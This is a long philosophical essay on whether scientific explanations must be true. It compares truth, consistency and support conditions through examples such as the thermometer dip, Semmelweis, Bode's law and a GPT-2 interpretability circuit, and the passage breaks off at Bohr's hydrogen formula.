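# Must scientific explanations be true? Truth conditions for explanation when inquiry is fallible and indirect

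## The question and the terms it needs

A scientific explanation answers a question about why something happens, whether a single event, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, or a regularity, such as the tendency of monopolies to charge more than competing firms do. Explaining is more than describing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates the difference with a field guide, which can describe a bird's appearance accurately without telling a biologist why the bird looks that way. Accuracy is therefore not enough to make an explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether it is even necessary. Some hold that an account which cites something false explains nothing. Others hold that an account need only be true for all anyone knows, since inquiry can go wrong and scientists seldom directly observe the causes they cite. The same disagreement now bears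 on artificial intelligence, where researchers offer accounts of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer.

### Two accounts

When a mercury thermometer goes into hot water, the column drops for a moment before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) used this as their first illustration in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, which shaped most later work on the subject. The heat reaches the glass first, so the glass expands, the space inside it grows, and the mercury sinks. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass, and the column rises.

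For each degree Celsius of warming, ordinary glass expands by about 27 millionths of its volume and mercury by about 180 millionths, according to Lumen Learning's *Thermal Expansion of Solids and Liquids*, an online physics text. Suppose the water is 50 degrees hotter than the thermometer. When only the glass has warmed, the space inside it has grown by about 0.14 percent, because a hollow in glass expands at the same rate as the glass around it, and the mercury has not expanded. Once both are warm, the mercury has expanded by 0.9 percent. The surplus, a little under 0.8 percent, rises up the tube.

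The other account concerns GPT-2 small, an early language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure that would produce this result: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The paper claims that the network carries out this procedure, and it names the parts of the network that perform each step. Researchers still study this example, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

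Hempel and Oppenheim supplied the terms for describing both cases. The *explanandum* is the phenomenon to be explained, or the sentence describing it. (They used the word only for the sentence. Many later writers use it more loosely, and the difference matters little.) The *explanans* is the set of statements someone offers to explain it. For the thermometer, the explanans includes statements about the particular case, such as that the tube is glass and that it went into hot water, and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Hempel and Oppenheim also required, among other conditions, that the explanandum follow logically from the explanans.

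The explanandum must be stated exactly. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Yet it gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that its accuracy on the task is roughly 80 percent. An account of why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" therefore does not yet explain why it ranks "Mary" above every other word in its vocabulary. The philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) similarly observed in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that a rise in temperature may explain why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

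### Potential explanations and factive words

Someone can see how an account would explain a fact without having any idea whether the account is true. *Why it doesn't matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive* (2014) defines a *potential explanation* as a hypothesis that, if true, would explain the fact. The three-step procedure for finding "Mary" is one potential explanation. Another, which Wang and colleagues also mention, is to output whichever name is not the subject of the last clause. Both procedures give "Mary", but that doesn't settle whether GPT-2 small follows either of them.

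A word is *factive* if it requires truth. "Knows" is factive, unlike "believes", because nobody can know that the butler did it if he is innocent. Is "explains" factive? A member of the public put this question to the philosopher Marc Lange on a website in 2008, with the butler as the example. The butler's nasty character and his grudge against the victim make it seem illuminating to hear that he did it, but does this explain the murder if he didn't? Lange (2008) replied that "Jones died because the butler killed him" is false if the butler did not kill him. He also noticed that scientists comparing rival theories will say that theory A explains one fact and theory B explains two, although the theories cannot both be true. He suggested that such remarks might be short for "if theory A is true, then it explains this fact". Using "potential explanation" for that sense leaves "explanation" free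 for the disputed one. If "explains" is factive in the disputed sense, then a theory that explains something is true, as Bertrand spells out for explanations in metaphysics.

### The truth condition and its two rivals

According to the *truth condition*, an account explains a phenomenon only if every statement in its explanans is true. The thermometer account meets this condition if glass and mercury behave as it describes, and the butler story fails it if the butler is innocent. In recent work the view is often called "veritism". Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, quotes the philosopher Christopher Pincock's formula that "truth is a necessary condition on explanation", though her own concern is with idealizations, assumptions that scientists use in an explanation although they know them to be false. The condition makes truth necessary but leaves open what else an explanation needs, and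 the field guide shows that it does need something else.

"True for all we know" has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a claim is true for all we know when our information does not rule it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* treats phrases of this kind in this way. Replacing the truth condition with this reading gives the *consistency condition*: an account explains a phenomenon only if nothing we now know rules out its explanans. Replacing it with the strong reading gives the *support condition*: an account explains a phenomenon only if all the available evidence makes its explanans highly probable.

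Lipton retells a famous medical case that shows how far apart these are. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis was trying to find out why so many women who gave birth in his hospital died of childbed fever. One suggestion was that "epidemic influences" hung over the whole district. This met the consistency condition because nothing he knew contradicted it. A claim that medical students were infecting the women in the second of the hospital's two maternity wards would have failed the condition, because the students examined women only in the first.

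Semmelweis noticed that almost all the cases came from that first ward. An influence over the whole district does not explain this difference, so although the epidemic account was still consistent with his evidence, there was little reason to think it highly probable, and it failed the support condition. The students went straight from performing autopsies to examining women in the first ward. Semmelweis inferred that they were carrying an infection and had them disinfect their hands. Women in the first ward then caught the fever less often, and after that result the infection account also met the support condition.

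Anything that meets the support condition also meets the consistency condition, since evidence cannot both rule a statement out and make it highly probable. Neither condition guarantees truth. Whether an account meets them depends on the available information, so it can meet both at one time and fail them later, or meet them for one person and fail them for someone better informed.

That raises the question of what "known" covers. The encyclopedia's article repeats an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The mate of a salvage ship makes arithmetic mistakes while working from an old log, and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows anything to the contrary, but a more careful reading of the log would have put the wreck at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judged that the mate had said something false, though not because of anything anyone knew at the time.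 On the wording above, the mate's claim passes the consistency condition, because "now known" covers only what the people concerned do know, not what they would have learned by rechecking the log. A stricter version of the condition could include what they would have learned.

### Three questions that people run together

In arguments about the truth condition, it is easy to confuse three questions: what makes something an explanation, what entitles a person to offer it, and what makes it useful. Peña and Wright (2023), in *Philosophical Problems in Science*, draw part of this distinction by separating the debate over what explanations are from the debate over what makes one better than another. Entitlement is a separate question because it depends on a person's evidence, and people with different evidence can offer the same account.

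Suppose a visitor to Semmelweis's hospital had guessed, with no evidence, that the students' hands were to blame. The guess was right, so the visitor's account met the truth condition for explanation, but the visitor was not entitled to assert it. A careful scientist whose evidence all points to a false hypothesis is entitled to offer it, but the two sides dispute whether it is an explanation. An account can also be of little use even when it is true and people are entitled to assert it. In Lipton's example, someone says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". This is very likely correct, and anyone is entitled to say it, but it gives almost no understanding. For Potochnik, a useful explanation must be able to produce understanding in the people who want it, and what puzzles one researcher may not puzzle another.

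The truth condition answers, at least in part, the question of what makes something an explanation, as do the consistency and support conditions as stated here. But the support condition also looks very much like an answer to the question of entitlement, and much of the dispute is over whether it can answer both questions.

Some philosophers, including Carl Craver, use "explanation" for the facts in the world that produce a phenomenon, not for what people say or write about those facts. Peña and Wright call this the ontic conception and contrast it with the epistemic conception, on which explanations are representations. Facts cannot be false, so on Craver's usage the truth condition would exclude nothing. The condition applies to statements, so a reader who prefers his usage can apply the condition to the texts that describe explanations.

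### Fallible and indirect

Calling inquiry *fallible* means that good evidence can support a false claim. Lipton notes that a hypothesis may be false even when all the data are correct, because the data do not logically entail it. Norton argues in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) that however strongly experience supports a claim about the world, the claim may still be false, even if that is extremely unlikely. He does not think this should alarm anyone, because in established sciences the support is so strong that people can, for practical purposes, treat it as assuring them of the truth. But he points out that physicists widely expect general relativity, their best theory of gravity, to fail at very small scales.

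Inquiry is *indirect* in the sense that it infers most causes from their effects. For example, an astronomer measures a shift in a star's light toward the red end of the spectrum and infers that the star is receding, because the recession would explain the shift.

Electric charge is a more familiar example. People see only its effects, such as a rubbed comb lifting scraps of paper. Another effect can be seen in an electroscope, a simple detector in which two gold leaves hang side by side from a metal rod. When a charged object touches the rod, the leaves spring apart. The standard account is that charge has spread to both leaves and that like charges repel. So the charge explains why the leaves part, and their parting is a reason to believe in the charge. Lipton calls such explanations "self-evidencing" and regards the circularity as harmless. Other tests can add support, but each of them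 also detects charge through its effects.

### Mechanisms and neural networks

Many scientific explanations describe a *mechanism*, which is a set of parts and activities organized so that together they produce a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely adopted definition along these lines and illustrates it with the greenhouse effect. The parts include the sun, the Earth and the gases of the atmosphere. Sunlight passes through the gases and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and the gases absorb it, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. A mechanism differs from a heap of parts because it is organized, and its organization includes order in time. In the thermometer example, if the heat reached the mercury before the glass, the parts and the laws would be the same, but the column would not drop first.

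A neural network is a long calculation done in stages, called *layers*, each of which works on the results of the previous ones. Its *weights* are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the intermediate results for a particular input, so "Mary and John" produces different activations from "Alice and Bob". GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each containing 12 *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. An *interpretability claim* is a statement about what happens inside such a network when it produces some behavior. For example, Wang and colleagues claimed that certain heads detect that "John" has already occurred, that others steer later heads away from "John", and that those later heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", toward the output. Their full account covers 26 heads, which form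 a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a given task.

Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation exactly, which no one can do with the charge on a gold leaf. But researchers have to infer that an attention head "copies names" from how it behaves over many sentences and from how the output changes when they alter its activations.

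## The requirement that explanations be true

### Four conditions of adequacy

For Hempel and Oppenheim, a sound explanation has to meet four conditions, and truth is the last of them:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. The explanans has empirical content, which means that observation or experiment could at least in principle test it.
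4. The statements in the explanans are true.

Hempel and Oppenheim called their first three conditions logical and the fourth, that the explanans be true, empirical. The third, that the explanans have empirical content, adds nothing strictly new, since an explanans that entails something observable already has a checkable consequence. They listed it separately because some arguments offered as explanations violated it.

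A false account can meet the first three conditions. Suppose someone says that the column in the thermometer dips because mercury always shrinks when it starts to warm and swells only later. If the tube keeps its size, it follows that the column will drop and then rise. The derivation needs the supposed law about mercury, which anyone could test by heating some mercury. The account fails only the fourth condition, because mercury swells from the start.

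Later in the paper, Hempel and Oppenheim put this more formally. Let T be a general statement, C a statement about the particular case, and E the explanandum. The pair (T, C) is a potential explanans for E only if E follows from T and C together but not from C alone. They add further requirements to rule out trivial cases. A potential explanans is an explanans if T and C are also true. They reserve the word "law" for true statements, and call a statement "lawlike" if it has every feature of a law except, possibly, truth. The statement that mercury shrinks at first is lawlike, but it isn't a law because it is false.

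### The argument from refuted theories

Hempel and Oppenheim thought it obvious that an explanans must be factually correct in some sense, but they considered requiring less than truth. Under this weaker requirement, the support condition, the explanans need only be highly confirmed by all the relevant evidence available. They rejected it because of what it implies about theories that scientists once had good reason to believe.

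One such theory is Bode's formula for the distances of the planets from the sun, which they used to make the same point about laws. The formula adds 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then divides by 10. The results roughly match the planets' distances, counting the Earth's distance as 1. When Johann Bode promoted the formula in the 1770s, it fitted the six known planets but left a gap at 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, where the formula gives 19.6. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres in the gap. But in 1846 astronomers found Neptune at 30.1, where the formula gives 38.8.

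Suppose an astronomer in 1840 asks why Uranus is about 19 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, and answers that the planets obey Bode's formula and Uranus is the next planet after Saturn. If the evidence at the time made the formula highly probable, as Hempel and Oppenheim say the original evidence did, then the answer meets the support condition in 1840 and counts as a correct explanation. By 1850 the evidence includes Neptune and makes the formula highly improbable, so the answer no longer meets the condition. The answer was therefore a correct explanation and then stopped being one, although neither the answer nor Uranus's orbit had changed.

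According to Hempel and Oppenheim, people would instead say that in 1840 the answer was probably correct, and that the discovery of Neptune made it highly probable that the answer was wrong and always had been. Under the truth condition, the discovery changed what astronomers had reason to believe about the answer, but not whether it was a correct explanation. The consistency condition has the same problem as the support condition, because in 1840 nobody knew of a planet that broke the pattern.

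The support condition also gives an odd result when evidence improves. Before Semmelweis collected his evidence about the two maternity wards, nothing made it highly probable that the students were carrying an infection on their hands. So on the support condition, the infection did not yet explain the deaths, although it was already causing them.

Under the truth condition, nobody can ever definitely know that a statement is a law, since evidence only makes the statement more or less probable. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted this consequence in a footnote.

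Hempel and Oppenheim's argument has a weak point in the word "correct". People say that Ptolemy had an explanation of why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards among the stars, even though they know his Earth-centered system was wrong. They would not say that he had a correct explanation. A defender of the support condition can therefore accept everything Hempel and Oppenheim say about correct explanations and still hold that a well-supported false account is an explanation. One could reply that Ptolemy had only a potential explanation, but the defender can answer that this just assumes the stricter use of "explanation". The truth condition therefore needs other arguments as well.

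### "Because" and control

One of these arguments starts from the word "because" rather than "explanation". Lange's point about the butler also applies to scientific causes. It is a contradiction to say that the column dropped because the glass expanded, but that the glass did not expand. An explanation answers a why-question, usually with "because". If "because" is factive, someone who cites a false cause has not answered the question, however good their evidence was.

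This supports only part of the fourth condition. It requires whatever follows "because" to be true, while the fourth condition requires the whole explanans to be true, including the laws. A student who says that the column dropped because the glass expanded first has said something true, even if the student's figure for the expansion of glass is wrong.

*Explanation*, Lombrozo's review of psychological and philosophical research, describes a count by the philosopher James Overton of words in 781 articles from the journal *Science*. More than 90 percent of the articles contained "because", and more than 45 percent contained "explain" or a close variant. The writers often qualified "explain", as in "could explain". This makes sense if "explains" requires truth and the writers were unsure of it, and equally good sense if it requires strong evidence that they did not yet have. It fits the consistency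 condition less well, because if any account that nothing rules out already explains, the writers had little reason to add "could".

Another argument appeals to the purpose of explanation, which Hempel and Oppenheim held matters because it helps people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them. A false account of the cause tends to fail at this. Someone who knows that the column dips because the glass warms and expands first can correctly predict that a tube of fused quartz, which hardly expands, would almost remove the dip. Someone who thought that mercury shrinks at first would see no reason to change the tube. They might try to produce a dip by passing an electric current through the mercury, so that it warmed before the glass did, but the column would rise at once.

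But partly false accounts can also guide people well. Bode's formula gave nearly the right distance for Uranus before anyone had discovered it, and Semmelweis saved lives without knowing about bacteria. His remedy worked because he was right that the deaths depended on what the students carried on their hands. So the argument from control is a good reason to require that an explanation be right about what the effect depends on, which is roughly what the philosopher James Woodward requires, but a weaker reason to require that every statement in the explanans be true.

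### Explanations as facts or as representations

All of this assumes that explanations consist of statements. On Craver's ontic view, explanations "are facts, not representations", a line that Wright and Van Eck (2018) quote and attack in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*. The philosopher Wesley Salmon defended the ontic view by pointing to everyday speech. People say that the moon's gravity explains the tides, or that a drop in temperature explains why the pipes burst, and neither gravity nor a drop in temperature is a statement.

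In Wright and Van Eck's reconstruction, the main argument for the ontic view starts from the fact that "explanation" has several senses. In one legitimate sense it refers to things in the world, and in the others it refers to texts. The argument holds that the texts only represent explanations, so the actual explanations are the things in the world. Wright and Van Eck accept that the word is ambiguous but deny that this makes the worldly sense literal. They borrow a comparison from Collins (1966). People say that a key opens a door, but the key opens nothing until someone uses it. Similarly, the moon's gravity causes the tides whether or not anyone is there, but explains them only when someone cites it.

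Wright and Van Eck also argue that the ontic view has trouble with general explanations. Its defenders usually take causes to be particular events, such as this hot water warming this tube. But science mostly explains general facts, such as why mercury thermometers dip, and hot water cannot warm a class of thermometers. So Wright and Van Eck think the ontic view has to give up either its claim that explanations are concrete things in the world or many of the explanations scientists care about.

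The comparison with the key weakens the argument from everyday remarks, but the ontic view keeps some support. It is natural to say that rising temperatures explained rising seas before any scientist had noticed the connection. Wright and Van Eck have to treat such remarks as figures of speech, and a defender of the ontic view can fairly ask them to justify doing so.

Craver applies the demand for truth to the texts that describe explanations rather than to explanations themselves. In a passage quoted in Tonkin's *Explanation and Truth* (2024), he says that good models of mechanisms are good partly because they "correctly represent objective explanations". If explanations are instead representations, they can be false, and excluding the false ones requires an argument. Panagiotis Karadimas, writing in *Philosophical Problems in Science*, treats this as an advantage of the epistemic conception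 because the ontic one rules out explanations that involve false propositions, but those who accept the truth condition won't see that as a loss.

The two views usually agree about particular cases. In *The Meta-Explanatory Question*, Franklin-Hall discusses the open problem of why India and Eurasia moved toward each other at 14 centimeters a year between 65 and 50 million years ago, twice the speed at which continents approach each other today. One proposal is that a column of rising lava, the Reunion Plume, pushed India along. Another is that the Earth's crust was sinking in two zones between the continents, instead of the usual one. If the plume never existed, Craver would say there was no such fact to explain the speed, and Wright and Van Eck could say the plume account misrepresents what happened. Franklin-Hall notes that the account would then fail on most theories of explanation, since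 they require the content of an explanation to be true or nearly so. The dispute over what explanations are therefore does little to settle whether they must be true.

### What people call an explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim appealed to "sound common usage" when they rejected the support condition, but they did not collect any evidence about usage. Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues (2012) collected such evidence in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*. They recruited 297 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 259 after removing repeat entries. Each participant read three short stories about scientists investigating the origin of life, of color experiences or of gamma-ray bursts.

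In one story, a little-known scientist called Dr. Nikro posts his calculations about how color experiences arise in the brain on his website. The calculations fit well with accepted theories and lead him to understand how the brain actually produces these experiences. In a second version, he understands only a possible way the brain produces them. In a third, he understands a possible way that later turns out to be false. Participants rated how far they agreed that the calculations were an explanation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The instructions separated this question from whether the explanation was good or satisfying.

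Braverman and colleagues divided the participants by how many college science courses they had taken. These are the average ratings, with the number of responses in parentheses:

| What the scientist understands | Fewer than five courses | Five or more courses |
|---|---|---|
| How it actually happens | 1.29 (37) | 0.77 (26) |
| How it possibly happens | 1.31 (58) | 0.97 (32) |
| How it possibly happens, later shown false | −0.14 (51) | 0.09 (22) |

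The less trained participants rated false accounts clearly lower than accurate ones. Among the more trained participants, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Neither group's ratings differed detectably between accounts that were actually accurate and those that were only possibly accurate. Braverman and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that practicing scientists do not share the philosophers' view that explanations must be accurate, and said more research was desirable.

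Even "tentative" may be too strong a word for the finding about false accounts, because it depends on failing to detect a difference in only 48 responses. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.4 to 1.8 points for the drop among the more trained participants. The other group's drop of 1.4 points falls within that range, so the two groups may not differ at all. Five college courses also don't make someone a scientist, and Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that professional scientists might answer differently.

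The false accounts are also difficult to use as a test of the truth condition because, by the end of the story, everyone knows they are false, so they fail the consistency and support conditions as well. Low ratings would fit all three conditions, and the actual ratings, which were close to neutral, do not clearly fit any of them. The possibly accurate accounts are a better test. If people required truth, they should have been less willing to call an account an explanation when they knew it might be wrong, but they were not. However, the stories described these accounts as having other theoretical virtues, and readers may have assumed that they were true. The question also used the noun "explanation", which people apply to Ptolemy's system too. It didn't ask whether the account was a correct explanation, or whether the phenomenon happened because of what the account described.

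Waskan, Harmon and colleagues (2014), in *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*, tested a different requirement, that someone must understand the phenomenon through the explanation. In one of their experiments, as Lombrozo describes it, participants read a popular science article about Dr. Brown and his complex computer model of gamma-ray bursts. In one version, Dr. Brown finds patterns in the model that allow him and other astrophysicists to understand the bursts. In another, nobody has found the patterns yet but someone eventually will. In a third, the model is too complex for anyone ever to understand the bursts through it.

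The researchers later asked participants whether the article had contained a sentence saying that Dr. Brown's work provided an explanation of the bursts. It had not, but the researchers reasoned that people who thought of the model as an explanation would be more likely to misremember seeing the sentence. More than 80 percent of participants made this error when the model had produced understanding, compared with about 50 percent in each of the other two versions. Practicing scientists made fewer errors overall but showed the same pattern. Waskan and colleagues concluded that both scientists and laypeople require an explanation to actually make its target intelligible. Lombrozo suggests that participants may have been responding to whether the model definitely contained the patterns rather than to whether anyone understood them.

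In a later study with simpler cases, *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) asked people about a vice-president who tells the chairman of a company how a new program would produce a side effect. Their average agreement that the vice-president had offered an explanation was 5.3 on a seven-point scale when the story stated that he understood this himself, and 3.5 when it stated that he did not. The chairman's understanding also affected their ratings, but less.

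### How much usage can settle

None of these experiments on understanding tested whether explanations must be true. But they raise a problem for anyone who defends the fourth condition by appealing to usage, because an explanation could meet all four conditions even if nobody could ever understand it. If usage is a good enough reason to reject the support condition, it may also be a good enough reason to add a fifth condition about understanding, which Hempel and Oppenheim did not want.

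Hempel and Oppenheim did not always defer to common usage. People say that a car turned over because a tire blew out at high speed. Hempel and Oppenheim count this explanation as incomplete, since it states no laws and nobody could have predicted the accident from it alone. The word "sound" in "sound common usage" therefore matters, because they followed usage where they thought it reflected something important about science and corrected it elsewhere. That is reasonable, but it requires some other argument, such as the one about control, to show that what usage reflects is important.

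How much weight usage deserves also depends on what makes a condition on explanation the right one, and Franklin-Hall distinguishes several answers. If a condition is right because it reflects what people mean by "explanation", careful studies of usage could in principle settle whether explanations must be true, though researchers would need to ask about "because" and "correct explanation" as well as "explanation" alone. If it is right because it serves aims such as prediction and control, what matters is whether false accounts frustrate those aims. Realists think the right conditions do not depend on human concepts or interests, so they can treat usage only as a clue.

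Usage also doesn't prevent anyone from defining a concept relative to evidence. Hempel and Oppenheim did this in the same paper for "emergence", the supposed impossibility of explaining certain features of a whole, such as the transparency of water, from facts about its parts. They argued that a feature is emergent only relative to the theories available. A feature can therefore stop being emergent without itself changing, and they did not treat this as an objection. A philosopher could define "explanation relative to the evidence of 1840" in a similar way. Bode's formula might meet that definition, but it would not follow that Uranus is where it is because of the formula.

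## Explanations that are true for all we know

Philosophers who want to weaken the truth condition can argue from the fallibility of inquiry, from its indirectness, or from the way scientists work, without relying on how people use the word "explanation". These arguments seem similar, but they support different replacements for the truth condition. Some favor the support condition, which requires the evidence to make the explanans highly probable. Others favor the consistency condition, which requires only that nothing we now know rules the explanans out.

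### The bare library

Philosophers have usually defined knowledge as justified true belief. In *Applications of small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) proposes dropping truth from the definition of scientific knowledge. He argues that even the strongest evidence can support a falsehood, so if knowledge required truth, nobody could affirm that any particular result of science is knowledge, and the best results would be only "candidates" for it. He thinks a definition of scientific knowledge should cover the core results of the best sciences, so he counts a result as scientific knowledge if it has very strong support from experience.

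*Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* illustrates this with a story. A ruler builds a Library of Truth to hold everything science has discovered, with a sign over the door that reads "Let none but truths enter here." A guard turns away any work unless someone can assure him that it is true. When the ruler visits a year later, the shelves are bare, and the guard explains that nobody could prove any work true. Meanwhile the scholars have secretly opened a Library of the Well-Justified, which fills quickly and serves later generations well.

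In *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, Norton (2026) doubts that a better definition of knowledge would let us identify what we know without risk of error. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1996 that people know something when their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those they may properly ignore, and he gave eight rules for deciding which those are. Norton replies that any such decision is itself a fallible inference. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist might have thought it proper to ignore possibilities that physicists took seriously after the development of quantum theory.

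Norton's argument is about knowledge, but a similar one applies to explanation:

1. A condition on explanation is acceptable only if people can use it to identify some of the explanations in current science.
2. Under the truth condition, identifying an explanation means establishing that its explanans is true.
3. Evidence can make an explanans highly probable, but it cannot establish that it is true.
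4. Therefore, the truth condition is not acceptable.

The third premise is at least as plausible for explanations as for single claims, because an explanans usually contains several statements. If it contains ten independent statements, each 99 percent probable, the chance that all are true is about 90 percent.

However, deleting truth works less well for explanation than for knowledge. Justified true belief without truth is still justified belief, but none of Hempel and Oppenheim's other three conditions concerns evidence, and the account on which mercury shrinks when it starts to warm meets them all. Someone who applies Norton's argument to explanation therefore has to replace truth with a requirement of strong evidence, which gives the support condition. The argument is no reason to accept the consistency condition, because the works in Norton's second library have to be well justified,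 which is a much higher standard than not having been refuted.

The argument's weak point is the word "establish". The sign in the story excludes falsehoods, but the guard excluded everything that nobody could prove. He could have followed the sign as well as anyone can by admitting every work with overwhelming evidence behind it and removing any that later turned out to be false. The shelves would then have filled. Similarly, the truth condition requires explanations to be true, but it doesn't specify how sure people must be before they call something an explanation.

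If Norton insists on certainty, the support condition fails too, because scientists can be wrong about how strong their evidence is. Norton's example in *Science Progresses with Gettier-Like Cases* (2025) is Edwin Hubble's 1929 report that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distances. Hubble thought he had reliable distances for 24 galaxies, but he had misidentified the type of star he used to measure them, and his distances were too small by a factor of 6 or 7. The proportionality still held because the error was nearly the same for every galaxy. But Hubble's evidence for it was weaker than he believed, and a guard at the Library of the Well-Justified could have made the same mistake.

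If fallible judgments are good enough, the truth condition is as usable as the support condition. Suppose an explanans is 99.99 percent probable and the account meets every other requirement. Then the account is 99.99 percent likely to be an explanation, even if explanations must be true. In *Small-r realism*, Norton (2025) holds that it is irrational not to accept a claim as true when the support for it is very strong. A chemist who accepts an explanans as true for this reason can call the account an explanation rather than a candidate.

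Norton could appeal to a remark he quotes from the philosopher Mark Kaplan, that once you are satisfied that a belief is well founded, there is "nothing to find out" by asking whether you also know it. Similarly, scientists have no test for truth beyond the tests that supply their evidence. But this shows only that people can have an explanation without being certain that they have one. Norton himself makes a similar point when he says that if knowledge requires truth, people can know something without knowing that they know it.

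### Causes known only through their effects

The argument from indirectness goes as follows:

1. Scientists learn about most causes only through their effects.
2. Other causes could have produced the same effects.
3. So the effects do not show which of the possible causes was at work.
4. A condition on explanation should not separate accounts that the evidence cannot separate.
5. Therefore, any account that fits the effects meets the condition.

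Norton illustrates the second premise with an example adapted from Bertrand Russell. A man in a town square sees that the tower clock reads noon. The clock may be working, or it may have stopped at some other noon, in which case it may or may not be noon now. He then sees that a clock in a shop window also reads noon. This gives him more evidence that it is noon, but perhaps a central system controls both clocks and someone has set them to noon during maintenance. However much evidence he collects, some possibility of error will remain.

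If the second premise means only this, it adds nothing to the claim that inquiry is fallible. The third step follows only if the evidence supports the possible causes equally, and often it doesn't. Norton recounts that someone once asked the physicist Richard Feynman whether he could prove that flying saucers were impossible. Feynman admitted that he couldn't, but he thought it much more likely that the reports came from human irrationality than from visitors from another world. Either cause could produce the reports, but the evidence still favors one of them.

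Indirect tests can also help distinguish between proposed causes that at first seem equally good. In the 1890s, physicists disagreed about cathode rays, which make the glass of a nearly empty tube glow when a current passes through it. Some thought the rays were waves in the ether, a medium supposed to fill all space, while others thought they were streams of charged particles. As Norton (2026) describes in *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress*, J. J. Thomson found in 1897 that electric and magnetic fields bent the rays exactly as they would bend a stream of negatively charged particles. He used the amount of bending to calculate a single ratio of mass to charge for the particles, which physicists now call electrons. Thomson observed only the rays' effects, not the electrons themselves, but those effects were strong evidence against the wave theory.

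Some philosophers hold that every theory has rivals that the evidence supports equally well. Norton replies that this claim depends on a crude view of evidence, on which a hypothesis gains support just by implying what people observe. On that view, the evidence supports an ancient universe no better than one that began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Norton says there is abundant evidence for an ancient world and none for a recent beginning. A skeptic could answer that the fossils would look the same either way, so Norton has assumed the point at issue. But this doubt applies to all beliefs about the past and gives no particular reason to change the conditions on explanation.

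Sometimes the evidence really is tied between rival accounts. Suppose that before Thomson's experiments it was evenly balanced between waves and particles. Two incompatible accounts cannot both be more than 50 percent probable, so neither would have met the support condition. Both would have met the consistency condition, since nothing known at the time ruled out either one. So far as indirectness supports a weaker condition, it supports the consistency condition and counts against the support condition.

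Even in a tie, the fourth premise is doubtful. A physicist in 1896 could have accurately said that either waves or particles explained the glow, and that nobody yet knew which. Under the consistency condition, the physicist would have had to say that both accounts explained it, although the glass could not have glowed both because the rays were waves in the ether and because they were particles instead.

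### Expecting to be wrong

Scientists routinely call their accounts explanations while expecting to revise some of them. John Dewey made a similar point about knowledge in a remark that opens *Truth, fallibility and the growth of knowledge* (2010): what counts as settled in science is available for use in further inquiry, but remains open to revision. This suggests a third argument:

1. Scientists call their current accounts explanations.
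2. They expect some of these accounts to turn out false.
3. If explanations had to be true, they could not consistently do both.
4. Therefore, explanations as scientists understand them need not be true.

The third premise is mistaken, and one of Norton's own calculations shows why. A 20-year-old man in the United States has about a 1 in 810 chance of dying within a year. Suppose that 810 such men each conclude every morning that they will survive the day. Over a year they draw about 295,650 conclusions, of which roughly one is false. Each man is right to trust his conclusion each morning, even though everyone can expect one of the conclusions to be false. Similarly, scientists can call each of a thousand accounts an explanation, mean that it is true, and still expect a few of them to be false.

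Scientists sometimes explain things with theories they expect to fail in some cases. Physicists expect general relativity to break down at very small scales and, Norton adds, quantum theory to break down in very intense gravity. But if they expect general relativity to fail somewhere, the evidence does not make it highly probable that the theory holds everywhere, so the unrestricted theory fails the support condition too. Defenders of either condition can solve this by limiting the explanans to cases where the theory works, such as planetary orbits.

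In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) drew a more radical conclusion from scientific practice. He distinguished "this theory explains the fact" from "we have an explanation". He argued that the first implies neither that the theory is true nor that anyone should accept it, and that the second adds only that the theory is acceptable. To accept a theory, in his sense, is to believe that it fits everything observable and to commit to working within it. People can do this without believing its claims about unobservable things such as electrons.

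Van Fraassen's evidence is that people say Newton's theory explained the tides, Huygens's the diffraction of light, and Rutherford's the scattering of alpha particles by atoms, although they know that all three theories are false. He says that Newton had an explanation of the tides, but also that Newton's theory is not correct. If having an explanation meant having a true theory, he would be contradicting himself, because a theory that was true in Newton's time would still be true.

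Another of his examples is Niels Bohr's theory of the hydrogen atom. Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. Before Bohr, physicists had found by trial that a simple formula fits them:

f = R(1/m² − 1/n²)

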